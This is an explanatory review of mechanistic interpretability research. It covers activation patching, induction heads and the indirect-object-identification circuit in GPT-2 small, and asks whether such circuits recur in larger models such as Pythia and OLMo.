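# Circuits found in GPT-2-scale and toy models, and whether they hold in larger language models

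## What a circuit is and what would count as confirming one in a larger model

Mechanistic interpretability examines the parts inside a neural network, rather than only its outputs, to explain how it produces its behaviour. Its central concept is the circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as repeating a phrase or picking the right name in a sentence. Work on circuits began with image-recognition networks and moved to language models around 2021. In 2022 and 2023, several groups explained parts of small networks in unusual detail. The language models people use every day are far larger, and a correct account of a small network does not by itself show that a large one works the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists scalability as an open problem.

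### The parts of a language model

The language models discussed here are all transformers, the design behind nearly every current system. A transformer takes text, such as "The Colosseum is in", and predicts what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for models of the GPT-2 generation). Rare words often split into several tokens, but this example treats "Colosseum" as one for simplicity. At the end, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a raw score, called its logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. A good model gives "Rome" a high logit. Researchers usually compare it with the logit of a chosen wrong answer, such as "Paris", and call the gap the logit difference. Because the formula exponentiates the scores, a logit difference of 3 makes "Rome" about twenty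 times as probable as "Paris".

Between input and output, the model keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the parts of the model communicate. The vector starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. Layers don't overwrite earlier contributions, though a later layer can cancel one by adding its negative. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and so are the logits, apart from a rescaling at the end. This makes it possible to calculate how much any single component directly raised the logit for "Rome" relative to "Paris".

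An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues write the output of a head at position *i* as

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*. The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the shares of attention that fall on each position, and they add up to one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from there and in what form it writes the copy down. So what a head attends to and what it copies are separate matters. A head at "in" might attend mostly to "Colosseum" and copy the part of that vector that concerns location. Another might attend to the very same word and copy only the fact that it is a noun. A plot of attention would look identical for both, which is one reason why such plots make weak evidence.

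An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It passes the vector at that position through two matrices with a nonlinear step between them, then adds the result to the stream. At "Colosseum", for example, it might add facts about the building. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, the numbers set during training. They also say they have had much less success understanding MLP layers than attention layers, and the toy models in their paper contained no MLP layers.

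Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph. To test it, they switch off every node outside it and run what is left. Faithfulness is how closely the remainder reproduces the whole model's behaviour, measured for instance by the logit difference. A circuit is always defined for a particular task, such as completing certain sentences, so finding one doesn't show what the same heads do on other text.

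### Switching parts off, swapping them and reading them

Ablating a component means switching it off. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components rely on the average output as a baseline. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of similar sentences. This removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. A third method substitutes the component's output on a different prompt.

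Ablating a component, or switching it off, disturbs all the information it carries, so the experimenter cannot tell which part mattered. When a model runs on "The Colosseum is in", for example, its activations (the numbers inside the model) reflect that the text is English, that it states a location and that its subject is the Colosseum. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the activation at one chosen component with the saved one. This is repeated for every component of interest. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so if patching a component moves the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component must be handling the landmark or something that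 depends on it. With saved activations from an Italian version of the sentence, the same procedure points to the components that handle the language of the text.

The direction in which activations are copied between runs determines what the test shows. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the combination. Restoring the head alone in a run on two random words has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but corrupting the head in a clean run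 removes the answer. An unchanged output therefore doesn't establish that the relevant information lay elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these techniques for non-experts, interprets it that way.

When two components can stand in for each other, corrupting either one alone leaves the answer intact. In real models, some heads take up a job only when an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup recovered about 70 per cent of the loss. A small drop in performance after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component was unused. Path patching, which swaps activations only along chosen connections, helps with the separate problem of telling whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

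A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations without changing them. The method is common, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its uses and shortcomings. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough apparatus, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. In experiments with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes scored well above chance on a property that was distributed as random noise.

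To explain why interventions give better evidence, Millière and Buckner appeal to an account of causation from the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Patching comes close to performing that test. If overwriting one activation changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", then that activation made a difference to the answer. However, an intervention can push a network into a state that it never enters in normal operation, in which case the change in output may reflect damage rather than function. Using activations from a real, closely matched prompt reduces that risk, which is much of the reason to prefer patching to zero ablation.

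### Induction heads

The induction head is the simplest circuit component found across many language models. Take the text "The Colosseum is in Rome. The Colosseum". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "is" records that "Colosseum" came just before. At the second "Colosseum", the induction head uses this record to attend to "is" and raises the logit of "is" as the next token. The mechanism needs two heads in sequence, which is why Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

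*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, turned this into a definition that can be tested without reading the weights. The model is given a sequence of random tokens that is then repeated. An induction head attends from the current token to the token that followed its earlier copy, and its output raises that token's logit. Random tokens make this a hard test because the model can't rely on what it has memorized about which words follow which.

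The broader hypothesis in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that induction heads, or fuzzier versions of them, account for most in-context learning, defined as a model's growing accuracy as it gets further into a text. The paper studied 34 transformers, ablated more than 50,000 heads, and rated its evidence by model size. It rated the evidence strong and causal for small models made only of attention heads, but medium and correlational for the claim about *most* in-context learning in large models with MLP layers. There is a similar gap between what researchers can show in small and large models for other circuits.

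### Four findings and the scale they sit on

Four other studies supply the most detailed small-model results. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a tiny transformer does modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for the state of the board inside a network trained on Othello moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues traced where GPT-2 XL appears to store facts and then rewrote some of them (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

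| Study | Model and approximate size | Authors' institutions | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 layers, 117 million parameters | Redwood Research; UC Berkeley | Interventions on attention heads |
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer, 0.2 million | Independent researchers; UC Berkeley | Reading the weights, with ablations as a check |
| Li and colleagues | Othello network, 8 layers, 25 million | Harvard; MIT; Northeastern | Probes, then interventions on what the probes found |
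| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | MIT; Northeastern; Technion | Restoring internal states, then editing weights |

(The sizes of the addition and Othello networks follow from multiplying out the dimensions in the two papers.)

None of these institutions is a large AI company, and Redwood Research is a non-profit, but their work drew on industry research. The induction head and much of the vocabulary came from Anthropic, and OpenAI trained and released the two GPT-2 models. Researchers also moved between industry and independent work. Neel Nanda is an author of both Anthropic papers and led the addition study as an independent researcher. He then joined Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) on *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a Google DeepMind study of a model with 70 billion parameters.

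The affiliations are relevant to a dispute over whether safety research needs access to the most capable models. If small-model findings carry over to larger models, researchers with public weights and modest hardware can do much of the work. Otherwise, anyone who wants to check a frontier system's internals depends on the company that holds its weights.

The models in which circuits have been found are much smaller than the largest language models. The addition network has roughly 0.2 million parameters, GPT-2 small has about 500 times as many, and GPT-2 XL is about 13 times larger than GPT-2 small. EleutherAI's open model GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. Production systems go beyond this, but their makers mostly do not publish parameter counts. The computation needed to patch every attention head once, with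 a separate run for each, grows faster than the parameter count because larger models also tend to have more heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and Chinchilla has 5,120 (80 layers of 64), so patching them all would take roughly 20,000 times as much computation in Chinchilla.

These models differ in training as well as size. GPT-2 and Chinchilla both learned from general text, so researchers can look for the same kind of behaviour in each. The addition and Othello networks were each trained on a single task. A language model that can add learned to do so alongside many other tasks, from text in which sums are rare, so it could plausibly have learned a different method.

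### Three questions for a larger model

Whether a small-model finding holds in a larger model depends on whether the same kind of component is present, whether intervention shows it doing the same job, and how much of the behaviour the account explains.

A head may pass the random-token test for induction yet contribute nothing to the behaviour of interest, so presence is the easiest thing to establish and the least informative. Showing that the component does the job takes ablation or patching, preferably with a control, since disabling any large set of heads might harm a model. It is hardest to establish how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. This depends partly on faithfulness, which is how much of the logit difference or accuracy remains when only the circuit is running, and partly on the range of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds for the distribution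 of prompts that produced it, so a circuit might account for nearly all of the behaviour on one sentence template and much less on ordinary text.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, tested whether models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters rely on induction heads to pick up patterns in synthetic token sequences. All three models had induction heads. When the researchers zeroed the output of every induction head, the two smaller models fell to chance. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the drop came from losing induction heads in particular. The 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance, so induction heads explain most of its behaviour and something else explains the rest. Because the experiment used only artificial sequences, it falls well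 short of confirming the claim about in-context learning in general.

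## How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Given text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small almost always assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They chose it because a simple rule solves it: list the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this rule.

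### The prompts and their controls

A program generated the prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects. Some prompts put the repeated name first ("John and Mary") and others put it second. Across 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56. Since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$, the odds on a typical prompt were about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name over the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but its mean probability was only 49%.

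For mean ablation, the experimenters wrote a second set of prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar but no repeated name for the rule to eliminate. The experimenters averaged each head's output over these prompts, separately for each template and position. Averaging over the original prompts would have removed too little, because they all contain a repeated name and the average would still have encoded that repetition.

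### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The experimenter picks a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input to a later head or the final residual stream. The test then has three stages:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on its three-name counterpart, and save the activations of both runs.
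2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output swapped for its three-name value and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more and overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value. Everything after it computes normally.

The drop in logit difference measures how much the direct route from sender to receiver matters. Because the other heads are frozen, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers in between.

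### From the output back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. When they patched the paths from individual heads to the final residual stream, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) cut the logit difference sharply. At the last word, "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues call them "name mover heads" because they appear to copy whatever name they attend to. When they fed the vector for a name through each head's copying matrices, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

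What a head attends to depends on its query, a vector it computes at the current position and matches against earlier positions. To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the experimenters used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so in normal operation these heads steer attention away from the repeated subject. The paper calls them S-inhibition heads (S for subject).

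S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" and pass on two things about it. The token signal carries which name to avoid, and the position signal carries where the earlier copy of it stands. To separate them, the experimenters patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Exchanging the first two names, for example, moves the earlier "John" but leaves "John" as the repeated name, so it reverses the position signal alone. That took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model now preferred the wrong name. Reversing only the token signal left it at 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits these results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

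$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Each *s* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when an unrelated name replaces the subject. So position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The position signal seems to be relative, since patching from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "John"s had almost no effect (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

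The heads that detect the repetition act one step earlier. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one ("went"), using information that earlier heads, called previous token heads, stored there. Patching these detectors from sentences with an altered position signal reproduced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences where only the name changed reproduced less than 8%. The position signal therefore starts in these detectors, while the token signal presumably comes from the second "John" itself, which the S-inhibition heads attend to directly.

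Most of these labels also describe what the heads do on random text. On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 passed the standard induction test, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. In this circuit, though, the induction heads' output has an unusual use, as a pointer to the first "John" rather than a prediction that "went" comes next. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this works.

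| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
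| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are off |

### Heads that lower the right answer, and heads that take over

Two late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the correct name, "Mary", much as the name movers do, but reduce its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

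McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love", and lowering the logit of "love" makes "war" more likely. On the names task, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers its logit. The head is called "negative" only because the copied word is the correct answer in these prompts.

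To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything from the head's direct output except what copy suppression would produce. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the direct output entirely, and found that the stripped-down head kept 76.9% of the effect. This is strong evidence because it covers general text rather than one template, though the paper doesn't explain when the head suppresses strongly and when weakly. Removing the head's direct effect also turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This gives some support to the hedging idea, but a head could affect confidence without having formed for that purpose.

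Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they knocked out all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The paper lists eight of these backup heads, chosen with an admittedly arbitrary cut-off: four resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two follow the subject.

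This self-repair has at least two mechanisms. With the name movers gone, nothing strongly predicts "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to the two negative heads. The second mechanism is the backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers stop. The signal that controls the backup heads is largely unknown. For most of them, it doesn't seem to be the prediction of "Mary" in the residual stream, because deleting the vector component for "Mary" from their input made little difference.

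### Three tests of the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues tested their account against three criteria. To test faithfulness, they ablated every attention head outside the circuit. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original. A cruder circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the smaller, less accurate account, plausibly because it leaves out heads that lower the logit difference.

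Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same damage to both. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which suffices. Finding only one gives perfect faithfulness, but knocking it out leaves an explanation with nothing in it and a model that still works. Formally, if *F* is the average logit difference, *C* the circuit, *M* the whole model and *K* any set of heads in the circuit, then

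$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every *K*. There are far too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, and here the 26-head circuit clearly beat the 13-head one. But when a search added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire logit difference. The sets it found mix heads from several classes, one being 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, and nobody has a neat description of what they have in common. Under this search the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the cruder one, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the account misses.

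The minimality criterion checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, the experimenters looked for a set of other heads to knock out so that removing that head still made a difference. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value. Removing a whole class of heads had a much larger effect. Without the four S-inhibition heads, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24.

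All three tests left the MLP layers running, so the 87% reflects the 26 heads plus twelve MLP layers that the account doesn't explain. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all eleven together reversed the model's preference, giving a logit difference of −1.1. Knocking out the first MLP layer alone also reversed it. Wang and colleagues list the MLP layers among the parts they do not understand, along with the layer norms (the rescaling steps between layers) and why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

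### What happens when both names repeat

If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The logit difference fell to 1.23, or odds of about 3.4 to 1 for the correct name, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23% of prompts. Inserting a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not the cause. They predicted this weakness from the circuit, though they concede that somebody could have found these prompts without it.

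The prediction was only partly right, though. The rule gives no answer when it excludes both names, yet the model still chose correctly on 77% of prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated this discrepancy in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by running both the published circuit and the model on 200 prompts of each kind. They inserted different sentences, and the model did somewhat better on these prompts. The table gives mean logit differences.

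| Prompts | Whole model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts that repeat both names, where it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the test works. A circuit specifies which positions feed which heads, and in this one only the second "John" feeds the duplicate token heads. Mean ablation removes every other input to those heads, including the second "Mary". They can therefore detect only that John is repeated, so the S-inhibition heads suppress John and the circuit gives the right answer. Much of its success on these prompts thus came from the experimenters' choice of what to ablate. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second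 "John" and the second "Mary", which is consistent with the model's weaker performance.

When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads and no others. Adding ten connections from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.62, about 77% of the model's. The model did better when "Mary" came first in the sentence. Head 2.2, a previous token head, attends mostly to whichever name appears first and may help to break the tie. The heads therefore carry over to the new prompts, but the three-step rule that summarises them does not describe how the model handles two repeated names.

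Even on the standard prompts, the model may not always use the same circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, these circuits varied considerably and clustered by prompt format. The 26-head circuit describes an average over templates, which can include connections that matter for one word order and not for another.

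### A misleading direction for the position signal

The S-inhibition heads send a position signal, so researchers might look for the direction in the model's vectors that carries it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this search can mislead. The paper uses an automatic method that adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer. The method found such a direction, which seemed to carry the positions of the names, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task according to the original circuit analysis.

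The mathematics behind this is short. Let *u* be a direction whose value differs between two prompts but that no later component reads. Let *w* be a direction that could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Neither carries the position signal to the output in normal operation. Now take the mixture $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$, where *u* and *w* are perpendicular and of length one, and patch from prompt A into prompt B along *v*. If *a* and *b* are the two activations, the patched activation is

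$$b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u \cdot a - u \cdot b)\,(u + w)$$

The difference between the prompts comes entirely from *u*. But the patch also moves the activation along *w*, which changes the answer through a pathway that the model wasn't using.

Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same position information that held up under further experiments, and they argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the problem than patching inside an MLP layer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that reasonable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and that the practical examples are artefacts of how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. The dispute is about how precisely the position signal can be located. It doesn't affect the original evidence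 for the signal, because Wang's team patched the complete outputs of heads and did not search for a direction.

### Why one test gives 99% and another 80%

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested the same model on 300 prompts of the same type and found an accuracy of 79.7%. They describe this as within the range that Wang's team reported, but that team's headline figure was 99.3% and measured something different.

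The 99.3% is the share of prompts on which "Mary" scores higher than "John", so no other word can affect it. Several recent papers make the same comparison. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores predictions on the two names only, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls GPT-2 small nearly perfect at the task as measured by logit difference. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead let the model write freely and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. "Mary" can be 35 times as likely as "John" and still less likely than a third word such as "the". Because the right name has a mean probability of 49%, this should happen on a fair number of prompts, and it probably accounts for most of the gap. The prompts also differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

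Most of the failures came from prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it largely hides failures in which the model ranks a third word above both. For the same reason, the name-choosing circuit doesn't explain everything the model does with these sentences.

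The study mainly looked for the cause inside the model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature most strongly associated with failure was automatically labelled "cryptographic keys". Removing it didn't help, as accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. This result doesn't support the explanation the label suggests, that GPT-2 confuses two senses of the word. With four other random selections of prompts, other features were most strongly associated with failure, but the "keys" prompts still failed at least 75% of the time, so the behaviour is real even though its mechanism is still unknown.

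### Retraining GPT-2 small and training a two-head version

Further training also tests whether the classes of heads are real units. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on the names task and repeated the circuit search. After three passes through the data, the logit difference had risen to 11.56. The original heads produced most of this difference, and newly recruited heads added about 2.2. One backup head, 10.10, had become a regular name mover. The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they lower the right answer's logit. When the team instead trained GPT-2 small to end the sentences with a random name, the name movers lost their ability to copy. Both kinds of training changed heads already identified in the circuit, which supports the roles originally assigned to them.

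The task can be done with far fewer components than GPT-2 small uses. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names. Each prompt contained two different names, then one of them again, then a marker, after which the model had to give the other name. A model with one layer and one attention head could narrow the answer to the two names in the prompt, but gave each a probability of about one half. With two heads and no MLP layers, a one-layer model reached 100% accuracy.

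One head raises the scores of both names. The other mostly raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. The model adds the two heads' contributions, so their effects on the wrong name's score roughly cancel out. The position of the names also matters, since a version without position information reached only about 70%.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than any single task requires, because the same components must serve many tasks. The experiment is consistent with this but can't establish it. The symbolic task has only 60 possible sequences, and the model trained on all of them, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that it learned a rule it could apply to new cases. GPT-2 small has to find the names at varying positions in varied sentences, which can use some 50,000 different tokens. Its longer route through duplicate detection and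 S-inhibition may result from sharing heads between tasks, or the harder task may simply require it.

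## The same circuit and the same method in models up to 70 billion parameters

GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and was trained on the same kind of text, so it is the easiest place to look for the name-choosing circuit again. Wang and colleagues briefly examined it and found some heads that did not fit the classes they had defined in GPT-2 small. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied the model in more detail. GPT-2 medium gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. It used most of the same components for a seemingly quite different task, giving the colour of one of several objects described in the prompt, although it gave the right colour on only 49.6% of prompts. The shared components therefore seem to do fairly general work, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.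 "Name mover heads" found in a larger model may likewise copy many things, and copy names here because the prompts are about names.

### The name circuit in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) carried out a much broader replication in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same dataset. Each model has 154 checkpoints, copies saved at different points in a training run of 300 billion tokens, so the team could watch a circuit form as well as compare model sizes. They measured behaviour in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because the circuit search requires so much compute, they ran it only on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, about 24 times the size of GPT-2 small.

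The team used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would change the output, because patching every connection separately would have taken too long across so many checkpoints. The gradient method takes a fixed number of runs regardless of the model's size. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Because the gradient method is approximate, they checked the roles of the heads with path patching.

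Every model except the smallest reached about the same performance on the name task. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every size studied, either just before the models began to choose the right name or at the same time. Models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, and the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

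Working backwards from the output, Tigges and colleagues found the same sequence as in GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name through S-inhibition to name moving. They also calculated how much of the effect at each step came from the expected kinds of heads. The share was more than 70% at the output, where the expected heads were name movers and copy suppression heads, and generally above 50% at the earlier steps. These shares stayed fairly level through training and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the outline of the circuit recurs, but up to half of the effect at the earlier steps came from heads outside the expected classes. The test for the detection step was also lenient, because any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score could count.

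The individual heads were less stable than the steps they carried out. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and performance on the task held up. Unlike the circuits in the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate token heads.

In Pythia, copy suppression heads help with the task, whereas in GPT-2 small they hurt performance by lowering the score of the right name, "Mary". Both names are already strongly predicted in Pythia by the time the residual stream reaches these heads, so the heads lower the score of the name that occurs most often, "John". The mechanism is the same in both models, but a search for "negative name movers", which are defined by the harm they do, would have missed it in Pythia.

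Circuits also tended to contain more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for the name task, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for three other tasks. Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth to more heads sharing each role, rather than to heads becoming more specialised. As models grow, more heads therefore carry out each step of a summary such as "detect, inhibit, copy", but the summary needs no extra steps.

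All of these models share one design and one training dataset, so the study can't distinguish what all language models learn from what only Pythia models learn. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this and add that results might be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach the answer.

### Three model families, three different results

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. It splits each MLP layer into 64 parts, called experts, and runs only eight of them for any one token. All three scored the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts.

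Xu selected heads by what they attend to. For example, a head counted as a possible name mover if, at the end of the sentence, it attended much more to "Mary" than to "John". Xu then applied mean ablation to the selected heads and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. The table gives the change in this rate in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
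|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In each model, a different kind of head mattered most. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers usually did much less damage. In OLMoE, removing the name mover candidates lowered top-prediction accuracy by 18 points, while removing random heads lowered it by an average of half a point across ten selections. The evidence for the OLMo name movers is weaker, because removing random heads there lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, with wide variation. Some effects also don't show up in top-prediction accuracy. Removing the S-inhibition candidates in OLMoE left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

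Removing the previous token heads had no effect on Pythia's accuracy in another of Xu's tasks, in which the model reads that a war lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to supply a later year. This suggests that removing them doesn't simply break Pythia, even though they feed information to many other heads. Across this task, the name task and two others, no two combinations of model and task gave the same main group of heads with a similar effect. Xu concludes that the method of finding circuits carries over between models but the circuits do not, and that researchers should work out each new model's circuit from scratch.

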